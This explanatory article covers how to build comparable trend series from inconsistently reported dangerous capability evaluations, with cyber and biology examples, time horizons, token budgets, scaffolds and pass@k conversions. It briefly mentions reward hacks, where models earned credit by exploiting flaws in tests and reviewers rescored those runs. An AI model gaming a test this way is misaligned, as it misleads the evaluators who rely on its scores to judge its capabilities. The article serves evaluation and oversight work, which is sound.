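# Building comparable score series from inconsistently reported dangerous capability evaluations

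## What a reported dangerous capability score consists of

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, guiding a novice towards a biological or chemical weapon, or carrying out AI research without human help. The tester gives the model a set of tasks or questions, checks the results and publishes a score.

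Developers publish many of these scores in system cards, or model cards, which accompany a new model and describe how the developer tested it. Developers differ in how many evaluations they report. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, reviewed what eight developers had published and counted ten biological-risk evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They found none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Other scores come from outside the companies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested more than 30 leading systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. METR, a research non-profit, publishes estimates for software work in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as new models appear.

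Nobody can tell from a single score how fast a capability is growing. Governments want to know because the pace determines how long they have to prepare, so evaluators plot the scores of successive models and draw a trend line through them. Ho and Berg value benchmarks, by which they mean fixed sets of questions with automatic grading, because no other kind of biological-risk evaluation allows easy numerical comparison over time and between companies. In a post for METR (2026) on the limitations of METR's method, one of the method's main authors considers the slope of the long-run trend more important than the exact figure for any particular model.

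A series of scores tracks progress in models only if the tests stayed the same, and often they did not. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, compared four software packages for one simple multiple-choice science test and found that each worded the instructions to the model differently. The wording made no clear difference to the score on that test, but set-up matters a good deal more when the model has to run programs and use tools.

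### One result, taken apart

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports one of AISI's results more fully than most evaluators report theirs. AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a word or part of one), would have an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies to AISI's own testing set-up and to tasks like those in its suite.

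That "16 minutes" depends on both the model and the protocol, which is everything else about how AISI ran the test: the task set, the software and tools around the model, the number of attempts, the token budget and the scoring rule. The protocol also includes the curve that converts raw results into minutes, since a tester can change it without changing the model.

A model's name does not fully identify what was tested. AISI tests checkpoints, which are saved states of a model during training, and several checkpoints can share one name. After its first tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, which completed a simulated cyberattack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. A later checkpoint can therefore raise the score without adding a model to the list. The programming interface used to reach the model can also change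 the score, although it belongs to the protocol rather than the model. Epoch AI cites the developer MiniMax, which reports a gap of 23 percentage points on one agent test between its own interface and a standard one.

The task set determines what the score measures. AISI's "narrow" cyber suite consists of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses, and success rates would fall if AISI replaced easy exercises with hard ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI's comparison of freely downloadable models with closed ones, uses only 70 of the institute's 96 tasks so that its results can be compared with older ones. Each task also has a human completion time. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Doubling all of these times would raise Sonnet 4.5's score from 16 minutes to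 32 without any change in the model's performance.

A model by itself only produces text. To attack a practice server, it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it act as an agent by supplying prompts, tools, memory and a loop that calls the model again after each step. Better scaffolds usually raise scores, and so does more elicitation, meaning testers' work to get the best performance a model is capable of. AISI once spent two weeks improving an agent's prompts, command-line tool and overall design, and the same model's success rate on AISI's cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the Sonnet 4.5 result, AISI deliberately used a simple scaffold to make models comparable. METR instead chooses a scaffold for each model after trials on a small development set. The resulting scores are closer to what each model can do, but the protocol varies from model to model.

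AISI's one-sentence result leaves out the number of attempts per task. In its trends report, AISI normally ran each task 10 times and averaged the success rates. In its comparison of open and closed models it allowed 5 attempts, and METR launches 6. If the tester averages, the score measures pass@1, the probability that a single attempt solves a task, and extra attempts make it more precise without pushing it up or down. If the tester gives credit when any attempt succeeds (pass@k, for k attempts), extra attempts push the score up. A task that a model solves in 3 of 10 attempts counts as 0.3 under averaging and as 1 under pass@10.

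The token budget is the most text that a model may read and write on one attempt before the tester stops it. AISI calls 2.5 million tokens relatively low and allows up to 100 million in its longer simulated attacks. It keeps the low cap on the narrow suite because without it, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. A larger budget either leaves the score unchanged or raises it, sometimes by a lot. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that at the current frontier, the 80% figure rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million.

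A person or program must then decide what counts as success. In many cyber exercises, the model must find a "flag", a short piece of text hidden behind a security weakness, and a program can check it. Biology tests often need more judgement. AISI has language models grade written laboratory instructions on a 10-point scale, where anything below 5 lacks an essential component. A pass mark of 7 would produce fewer passes than a pass mark of 5 from the same answers. At METR, human reviewers check runs that look like reward hacks, in which the model earned credit by exploiting a flaw in the test, and rescore them where necessary. Counting those runs as successes would produce a higher score.

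### Time horizon and doubling time

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. AISI estimated that Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80%. It fitted a curve to the results on all the tasks, in which the chance of success falls as the human completion time grows, and found the length at which the curve passes through 80%. It did not directly observe the model succeeding at 80% of a set of 16-minute tasks. The same runs and the same curve would give Sonnet 4.5 a longer horizon at 50%.

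A time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, though people often take it to mean how long a model can work unattended. METR points out that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original series, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

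The estimates are also rough. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The post on limitations states that it is unknown whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

The doubling time is how long a fitted exponential trend takes to double. If the best model has a horizon of 15 minutes one January and the best model a year later has a horizon of 60 minutes, the horizon has doubled twice in 12 months, so the doubling time is 6 months. In general, the doubling time is the elapsed time divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later horizon to the earlier one. With more than two models, evaluators fit a line to the logarithms of the horizons over time and calculate the doubling time from its slope.

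In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon of leading models was doubling every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth in a year. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which is 5.9-fold growth in a year. AISI describes the revision as an acceleration. Checking such a claim requires working out how much of the change in scores came from the models.

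### Model change and protocol change

Suppose that a tester scores model A under an old protocol and, some months later, model B under a new one. Write $S(A, \text{old})$ for the first score and $S(B, \text{new})$ for the second. Leaving chance aside, the difference between them splits into two parts:

$$S(B,\text{new}) - S(A,\text{old}) = [S(B,\text{old}) - S(A,\text{old})] + [S(B,\text{new}) - S(B,\text{old})]$$

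The first bracket is the change in score from changing the model while holding the protocol fixed, and the second is the change from changing the protocol while holding the model fixed. Both contain $S(B,\text{old})$, the score model B would have got under the old protocol, which nobody has measured in this example. This term cancels out of the total, so the two published scores are compatible with any value of it, and we can't separate the two effects using those scores alone.

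Two invented cases show what can go wrong. Changes are in percentage points.

| What changed in the protocol | A, old protocol | B, new protocol | B, old protocol (unpublished) | Change from model | Change from protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger token budget | 40% | 60% | 45% | +5 | +15 |
| Harder tasks | 40% | 40% | 60% | +20 | −20 |

With the larger budget, readers see a 20-point jump although B is only slightly better than A. If B had scored 58% under the old protocol, the reported scores would still be 40% and 60%, but the difference between the models would account for 18 of the 20 points. With the harder tasks, readers see no progress and miss a 20-point gain.

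The same thing happens to trend lines. Take horizons of 10, 20 and 40 minutes at intervals of six months, which is steady growth with a doubling time of six months. If the tester raises the token budget before the last test, and this alone doubles the measured horizon, the published series runs 10, 20, 80. The last interval now contains two doublings, and the doubling time appears to have fallen to three months. (Horizons grow by multiplication, so the equation applies to them once one counts in doublings.)

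METR has published different scores for the same models. For version 1.1 of its time horizon estimates, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, revised or removed some of the old ones, switched to different software for running the tests, and retested a number of older models. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Some of this is chance, so a strict version of the equation needs an error term. GPT-5's confidence interval was 68 to 281 minutes before the update and 117 to 480 after it. But older models mostly moved down and newer ones up, and METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, though the two estimates used slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a somewhat different range of difficulty.

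Outsiders can seldom measure a missing score themselves, because evaluators keep many of their tasks private and developers withdraw old models. Even METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. Readers often cannot tell whether the protocol changed, either. Ho and Berg complain that developers leave out of their system cards what elicitation they used and whether it was sufficient, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the reporting of limits on tokens, turns and time as not yet consistent. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, an increase that could be enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment.

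Even when every score is known, there may be more than one correct way to split the difference between model and protocol. If the tester in the larger token budget example also runs model A under the new protocol and gets 45%, the new protocol adds 5 points for A and 15 for B. B is then 5 points better than A under the old protocol and 15 points better under the new one. The 20-point difference can therefore be split into 5 points for the model and 15 for the protocol, or the reverse. The split depends on which protocol is used to compare the models, and the scores don't determine which one to use. This ambiguity is likely to be common in practice, since AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do.

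## Choosing what the series measures and recording how each score was made

The gap between two models can depend on the protocol, so anyone building a series has to choose a target quantity, the exact thing the series will measure. They should choose it before adjusting any scores, because someone who tries several quantities first can pick the one that gives the trend the slope they want.

### Three possible target quantities

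A series could track performance under one unchanging protocol, the best performance that anyone has elicited by a given date, or the performance available to an actor with a stated budget. Write $S(m,p)$ for the score of model $m$ under protocol $p$. Then

$$\text{Fixed}(m) = S(m,p_0)$$

$$\text{Best}(t) = \max \{\, S(m,p) : m \text{ and } p \text{ tried together by date } t \,\}$$

$$\text{Actor}(t,c) = \max \{\, S(m,p) : m \text{ and } p \text{ available at date } t \text{ for at most } c \,\}$$

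where $p_0$ is the protocol that the tester keeps throughout and $c$ is a sum of money. In the two maxima the scaffold, tools and token budget may vary, but the tasks and the scoring rule may not. Otherwise the maximum would go to whoever used the easiest test.

A fixed-protocol series is the simplest to interpret. The protocol term in the equation above is zero, so any difference between two scores comes from the models or from chance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites METR's time horizons as a good example, because METR applies one task suite, one scoring method and a small set of scaffolds to each batch of models.

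A protocol that suits this year's models may not suit next year's. GPT-5.5 does better in OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks when the scaffold uses compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of a long run as the record grows. A tester who froze a scaffold without compaction would understate the ability of GPT-5.5 and probably of later models too. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in RedSage-Bench, a set of cybersecurity questions. The test software stopped the model at its first line break, and Qwen3.6 produced one while reasoning, before answering, so the software collected empty answers. Removing the rule, allowing enough tokens and stripping out the reasoning before grading raised the score by 85.9 percentage points. A series that kept the rule for consistency would have shown a false collapse in ability.

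A best-so-far series avoids this problem by taking the score from whichever set-up worked best. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. The series would keep the 55.4%. The best score is the natural measure for someone who wants to know whether a dangerous result is already possible.

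However, the series is a poor measure of how fast models are improving. It rises when more people try, or when they spend more, even if no developer releases anything. It can't fall, and it is biased upward because, if ten testers get results that differ only by chance, it records only the luckiest result. Scores should also be dated by when they were achieved, so if someone builds a better scaffold in June for a model released in January, the higher score belongs in June.

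An actor-budget series is closest to the question a government would ask about a particular threat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small group with no more than undergraduate science training and about 15,000 dollars. OpenAI recommends that testers consider the expected cost of a success where they can measure success over repeated attempts. If each attempt costs $c$ and independently succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost is $c/p$. At 20 dollars an attempt, a 2% success rate means an expected cost of 1,000 dollars per success, which this group could afford. The calculation assumes that the group can tell when an attempt has succeeded and that a failed attempt has no consequence beyond the money spent, which may not hold for an attack on a defended network.

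Prices also affect an actor-budget series. If a developer halves a model's price, an actor can do more with it on the same budget. The series should show that gain, but readers shouldn't mistake it for a better model. A budget is also a poor measure of the actor's skill, which may decide whether they can build a good scaffold at all.

### Different data, different slopes

A fixed-protocol series requires running every model under the same protocol, which usually means retesting old ones. A best-so-far series requires all the published scores on the same tasks and the date of each. An actor-budget series requires each model's success rate at a range of costs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a cheap way to estimate these rates. The tester runs each agent once, records what it spends, and then works out which tasks it would have finished on a lower budget. The method can't show which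 tasks the agent would have finished on a higher one. DeepSeek v4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from extra money on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, but the testers had capped its run at a low limit, so the record covered only low budgets.

In the following invented example, all three series use the same tasks and the same pair of models, released a year apart.

| Series | Horizon of the older model | Horizon of the newer model | Doubling time |
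|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 12 months |
| Best so far | 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 6 months |
| Actor with 5 dollars per attempt | 5 minutes | 40 minutes | 4 months |

The best-so-far series grows faster here because the newer model makes better use of a large token budget and a good scaffold. The actor-budget series grows even faster because tokens also became cheaper. If the newer model had cost more per token, that series could have grown the slowest.

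Real data show this kind of gap even between two fixed protocols. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that AISI's cyber trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at its standard budget, with a doubling time of 40 to 50 days instead of 67 to 91. Describing a series as "performance under one unchanging protocol" is therefore incomplete unless the description includes the token budget.

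OpenAI says that if performance is still improving as the budget grows, testers should describe the result as performance under that scaffold and budget, not as a measured ceiling on capability. Its example is an AISI simulated attack in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. If testers have pushed elicitation as far as feasible and the score still rises, OpenAI wants them to call the score a lower bound.

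It would be wrong to read the reverse into this, that a score which has levelled off is a ceiling.

 

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that gains from larger token budgets vary sharply between tests. It treats a weak gain as a result of the protocol, since other scaffolds or tools might produce a larger one. A best-so-far series therefore records lower bounds on capability, even if the scores have levelled off.

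A fixed-protocol series, preferably at two or more token budgets, is the best of the three for judging whether models are improving faster than before. The other two mix progress in models with testers' effort or with prices. A usable target quantity can be stated in one sentence, such as "mean pass@1 on all 40 tasks of version 1.2, with safeguards off, a simple scaffold and 2 million tokens per attempt, for the best publicly released model at each date".

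### The recording sheet

The next step is to record how the tester made each score, using the same form every time. The sheet below covers what a series needs, with example entries for an invented score on the right.

| Field | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact checkpoint, and the date of the run | Snapshot of 3 March, run on 10 March |
| Safeguards | On or off, and how many tasks the model refused | Off; 1 of 37 refused |
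| Task set | Suite version, tasks run, tasks in the full set, reason for any gap | Version 1.2; 37 of 40; three would not start |
| Scaffold | Name and version, and how it handles long runs | Simple loop, version 0.4; no compaction |
| Tools | Every tool, including internet access | Command line and Python; no internet |
| Reasoning setting | Level of reasoning, and sampling settings | High; default temperature |
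| Limits | Tokens, turns, time and cost per attempt, and how often failures hit a limit | 2 million tokens; 30% of failures; 4 dollars on average |
| Trials | Attempts per task, and any discarded | 10; none discarded |
| Aggregation | Average, best of several or majority vote | Average over attempts, then over tasks |
| Grader | Program, person or model, its version, and the treatment of reward hacks and unreadable answers | Program checks for the flag; two hacks rescored as failures |
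| Error bars | Kind and size | 95% interval, 38% to 62% |
| Source | Document, date, page, and who ran the test | System card, 2 April, page 61; developer |

The date of the run matters because a model's name may not identify the version tested. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) points out that providers silently redirect a name in their programming interface to a newer version, so two papers written six months apart may have tested different models under the same name.

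Refusals can affect a model's score on a biology test more than its ability does. SecureBio, an organisation that designs such tests, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its sets, so it compares models on "refusal-corrected" scores. Without the correction, strengthening a model's safeguards would make the model seem less knowledgeable.

The sheet records how often failed attempts hit the limit because the limit alone doesn't show whether it held the model back. In the joint testing exercise behind *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached the cap of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, and another on 19%. A high rate suggests that the limit may have held the model back, but doesn't prove it. Doubling the first model's cap to 5 million tokens made little difference,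 and the testers concluded that the model was just wordy.

The answer format also belongs on the sheet. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, when they had to pick one answer from a list. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). OpenAI had used an early edition with slightly different questions, which complicates comparing the two sets of scores. Within each set, though, both models were given the same test, and o3 outscored o1 only on the harder version.

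If another model takes part in the test, the sheet should name it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open language model, uses a test in which a second model plays a customer. Changing that second model moved a result by as much as 23.7 points.

Berriche and colleagues ran ten models through eight cybersecurity tests under varied settings, which gives some idea of how much these details matter in a typical case. Their largest effects, such as that of the line-break rule, come from one setting breaking one model. When they changed only the method of extracting an answer from the model's text, the largest effect was 79.7 points but the median was 1.3. Most omissions on the sheet will therefore do little harm, but nobody can tell which ones from the score alone. The eight tests consist mainly of questions and answers, so they are a weak guide to tests of agents.

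### How much of the record is missing

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to improve reporting of chemical and biological tests. After consulting 23 experts, they set out 28 criteria, each with a minimum and a standard for full credit. For example, a developer who ran only part of a test meets the minimum by stating the number of questions used, and gets full credit by also stating the size of the full test and how they chose the subset. Full credit for elicitation requires reporting the token or time ceiling and the sampling settings. Developers can withhold sensitive details from the public if they show them to an independent party who vouches for them.

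STREAM assesses reporting rather than test quality, and several of its criteria, such as those on human baselines, matter little for a trend line. The most useful criterion for a series is the one on reporting results under alternative conditions. If a developer publishes one model's score both with and without a new scaffold, readers have the term missing from the previous section's equation.

Reed and colleagues assessed three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report met 16 in part or in full, and eight in full. But OpenAI's best-documented individual test at least partly met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19. No report described its elicitation in full. These were among the most detailed reports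 of the time, so others were probably worse. All three came out before STREAM, so the comparison can't show what developers have done since.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger audit, covering about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models, sorted into 50,461 combinations of model, test and metric. At least one of the few settings needed to repeat the test was missing in 96.5% of the combinations. The maximum number of tokens was missing in 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output, was missing in 93.9%. For tests of agents, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent were always missing.

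The audit covers AI tests of all kinds, and much of its data came from automatic converters and leaderboards. A setting may therefore appear in a developer's document but be missing from the database, so 96.5% probably overstates how much developers leave out. It is a fair measure of what someone would find missing after downloading the scores to plot them. Where developers and outsiders had both tested the same model on the same test, outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers' entries included none.

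Few scores have been independently checked, either. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Of 181 groups of results in which several organisations had used the same metric, 94 showed differences above the audit's 5% threshold, although that threshold doesn't account for chance. For example, Anthropic reported a score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a science test, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI suspects that different settings caused the gap but couldn't confirm it, because testers often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

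Papers that introduce tests are poor examples of disclosure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored twelve of them for disclosure on a scale from 0 to 1. The four on simple question-and-answer tests averaged 0.66, and the eight on tests of agents averaged 0.38. None of those eight disclosed what it cost to run the models, so they can't be used for an actor-budget series. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the exact averages deserve little weight.

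### Drifting methods on SWE-bench Verified

Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. They spent an afternoon on the documents and still couldn't decide which score to cite. The benchmark doesn't test a dangerous capability, but developers published enough about their methods for outsiders to follow the changes.

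Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500 tasks, dropped the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It seems to have kept that set-up for Claude Opus 4.5 and averaged the results over 5 trials. For Claude Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged over 25 trials. For Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 it went back to 5 trials and set reasoning to the maximum. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 put several models in one table, but only the scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 shared a method.

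OpenAI changed its method less. From o3-mini onwards it used a subset of 477 tasks, and where it gave details it averaged over 4 trials. Its scores were consistent with each other but not with Anthropic's. Google averaged Gemini 3's results over 10 trials, apparently on the full set, with a command line, a file tool and a tool for submitting the answer.

Some of these changes matter more than others. Going from 5 trials to 25 only reduces the noise between trials, by a factor of about 2.2. Leaving out 11 or 23 tasks can change the score by a few points at most. Turning reasoning on or removing a tool could change it by any amount.

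All of this can happen without bad faith. A developer close to a launch may lose some trials to a technical fault and publish the average of the rest. Developers also sometimes warn readers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, for example, cautions that scores from earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because graders, datasets and other details change.

One proposed remedy is to have independent organisations run the tests. Developers would submit a checkpoint at least a week before release. The tester would run it under a standard protocol and publish the result at launch. A developer that preferred its own tools could have a second run with them, and the tester would publish both scores. Supporters compare this with Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Euro NCAP has revised its tests many times, but marks ratings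 from different periods as not comparable.

The two runs would supply data for both a fixed-protocol series and a best-so-far series. The tester would still have to verify that the checkpoint closely matched the released model, which is difficult. Developers who benefit from flattering numbers also have little reason to take part. The proposal would not help with existing scores unless the testers also evaluated older models.

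### What to do about a missing field

For existing scores, the person building the series can ask the tester, bound the effect, flag the score or exclude it.

The first step, after a search of any published code and logs, is to ask the company. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the three companies and invited corrections before they finished. An answer goes on the sheet with its date and the name of whoever gave it, since readers can't check a private message the way they can check a page of a system card.

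Bounding works if the missing detail can move the score only so far. Suppose that a tester ran $n$ of $N$ tasks and the model solved a share $x$ of them. The score on the full set must lie between

$$\frac{nx}{N} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{nx + (N-n)}{N}$$

where the model fails all the omitted tasks at one extreme and solves them all at the other. A score of 70% on 489 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks means between 68.5% and 70.7% on the full set. On 477 tasks, it means between 66.8% and 71.4%. Two models that both scored 70%, one on each subset, could therefore differ by almost 4 points on the full set. If the trend looks much the same at both ends of every interval, the omission doesn't matter. An unknown number of attempts also allows a bound, because pass@k is never lower than pass@1. No such limit exists for an unknown scaffold or reasoning setting, and the largest effect from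 someone else's experiment is no substitute for one.

Flagging means keeping the score, marking it on the chart and fitting the trend with and without it. This is defensible if the missing detail affects only the noise, or if the same tester documented the same practice before and after, but not if the conclusion depends on the flagged score.

Excluding a score is right if a missing detail could change the conclusion and nobody can bound its effect. *Rufus-Air* applies a strict version of this rule to its table of published results, leaving out any score reported without the test version, even the developer's own. Applying such a rule to every field would leave almost nothing, since only 1,763 of the 50,461 combinations in Reuel and colleagues' audit have all the basic settings. The rule therefore has to depend on the field and the target quantity, roughly as follows.

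| Missing field, after asking | Fixed protocol | Best so far | Actor budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite version | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |
| Scaffold or tools | Exclude | Flag | Exclude |
| Token limit | Exclude | Flag | Bound from total cost, or exclude |
| Safeguards on or off | Exclude | Flag | Exclude |
| Average or best of several attempts | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Number of trials in an average | Flag | Flag | Flag |

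A best-so-far series can include scores with more missing details about how they were made, because a high score on known tasks shows that someone achieved it, whatever tools they used. A score belongs in a fixed-protocol series only if there is evidence that the tester used the protocol.

Excluding scores can distort a trend. If developers stop publishing token limits at about the time they start raising them, a rule that excludes scores without a published limit removes the highest recent scores and makes progress look slower. Before fitting a line, one should check whether the excluded scores cluster at one end of the series. If they do, the honest options are to start the series later, end it earlier or publish the trend both with and without the excluded scores.

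## Converting attempt counts and pass@k

Testers who run a model several times on each task can score the results in at least six ways. The table applies each method to a single task, with five independent attempts that each have a 0.3 chance of success.

| Convention | How the tester scores the task | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1, averaged over 5 trials | Share of trials that succeed | 0.30 |
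| pass@5 | Probability that at least one of 5 attempts succeeds | 0.83 |
| Solved at least once in 5 tries | 1 if any try succeeds, otherwise 0 | 0.83 |
| Majority vote over 5 | 1 if the most common answer is right | 0.16, if only one wrong answer is possible |
| Success on all 5 | 1 if every attempt succeeds | 0.002 |
| Best of 5 by score | Highest of 5 numerical scores | Depends on how much the scores vary |

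"Solved at least once in 5 tries" is a rough estimate of pass@5 from a single batch of attempts. It is right on average, but for any one task it can only be 0 or 1.

The gap between conventions is large in real data too. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) reports results for Codex-S, a programming model, on 164 short problems. Codex-S solved 37.7% of them with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% if any correct sample counted, but only 44.5% if it had to submit the sample it rated most probable. The paper describes pass@k as the best of k samples chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. A hacker often has something close to an oracle, because it's obvious when a break-in has worked, but someone asking for laboratory instructions usually can't tell a good answer from a bad one before trying it.

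Majority voting picks the most common answer, so it needs no oracle to identify the correct one. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists two scores for xAI's Grok 3 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Grok 3 scored 77.3% from single attempts and 93.3% from a majority vote over 64 attempts. A majority vote can't beat pass@k on the same samples, since the right answer must appear at least once to win. It can do worse than pass@1, as in the table, because voting can make a model that is usually wrong fail even more often. Converting a majority-vote score into pass@1 would require knowing how often each wrong answer came up.

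Labels often don't identify the scoring convention. Google DeepMind uses "multiple attempts" for results where the system selects one answer from several candidates, which is not pass@k. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* reports the company's own result on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad as pass@1, and other results from the website MathArena as "best of 32". "Best of 32" would be pass@32 only if the best answer was picked by checking against the answer key, but a judge or the model itself could have picked it.

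### Estimating pass@k from recorded attempts

If the tester publishes how many attempts succeeded on each task, anyone can calculate pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts. For a task with $n$ attempts and $c$ successes, Chen and colleagues use

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ attempts from $n$. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Averaging the result over tasks gives the score for the suite.

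If 2 of 10 attempts succeed and the series needs pass@5, the estimate is $1 - 56/252 = 0.778$. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 attempts, and 56 of them include neither success.

Chen and colleagues show that treating the observed rate of 0.2 as the true rate gives a biased estimate. The result, $1 - 0.8^5 = 0.672$, is more than 10 points below the unbiased estimate. Errors in the observed rate don't cancel, because an underestimate raises $(1-p)^k$ by more than an equal overestimate lowers it, so the calculated pass@k is too low on average. For example, a model with a true success rate of 0.1 fails all 10 attempts about 35% of the time. The calculation then gives 0 for every k, although the true pass@5 is 0.41.

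With $k=1$ the formula reduces to $c/n$, so counts always yield pass@1. With $k=n$ it gives 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. The formula cannot be used when $k$ is larger than $n$.

The best test settings depend on k, but converting a score to a different k by calculation does not change the settings used in the original run. For one of the smaller models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best sampling temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a more varied set of samples is more likely to include a correct one. Pass@1 calculated from a run at 0.8 will understate the score a tester would have achieved by optimizing for pass@1.

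### Bounds when only the suite average is available

Most reports give only one score for the whole suite, which can't be converted exactly to a different number of attempts. For example, Chen and colleagues' largest Codex model solves three of their problems with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, which average 0.36. If each problem had a 0.36 chance of success, pass@10 would be 0.99. Calculating pass@10 for each problem and then averaging gives 0.63, because ten attempts add little on the problem the model nearly always solves or the one it almost never does.

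It is still possible to say how far wrong a conversion can be. Let $p_i$ be the chance of success on task $i$, let $m$ be the average of these chances over $N$ tasks, and assume that attempts are independent. Then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

The lower bound holds because extra attempts can't reduce the chance of at least one success, so each term is at least $p_i$ and the average is at least $m$. The average equals $m$ only if the model either always or never solves each task.

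For the upper bound, the function $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ grows, so a small increase in $p$ helps a hard task more than an easy one. Making an easy task slightly harder and a hard task slightly easier by the same amount therefore raises pass@k while leaving $m$ unchanged. Nothing more can be gained in this way once all the tasks are equally hard. Together,

$$m \;\le\; \text{pass@}k \;\le\; 1-(1-m)^k$$

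With a mean pass@1 of 0.30, pass@10 can lie anywhere from 0.30 to $1 - 0.7^{10} = 0.97$.

Solving for $m$ gives the inverse. If a developer reports a pass@k of $P$, then

$$1-(1-P)^{1/k} \;\le\; m \;\le\; P$$

so a reported pass@10 of 0.60 allows a pass@1 from 0.09 to 0.60. The same reasoning converts pass@j into pass@k if one replaces $k$ in the formulas with the ratio $k/j$. For success on all k attempts the bounds run the other way, from $m^k$ up to $m$.

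Suppose a developer reports a pass@10 of 0.60 for last year's model and a pass@1 of 0.60 for this year's. Last year's model may have had a 0.3 chance per attempt on 62% of the tasks and no chance on the others, which gives a pass@10 of 0.60 but a pass@1 of only 0.19. In that case, pass@1 rose by 41 points, but a chart of the reported scores would show a flat line. Across all possible cases, the gain in pass@1 lies between 0 and 51 points.

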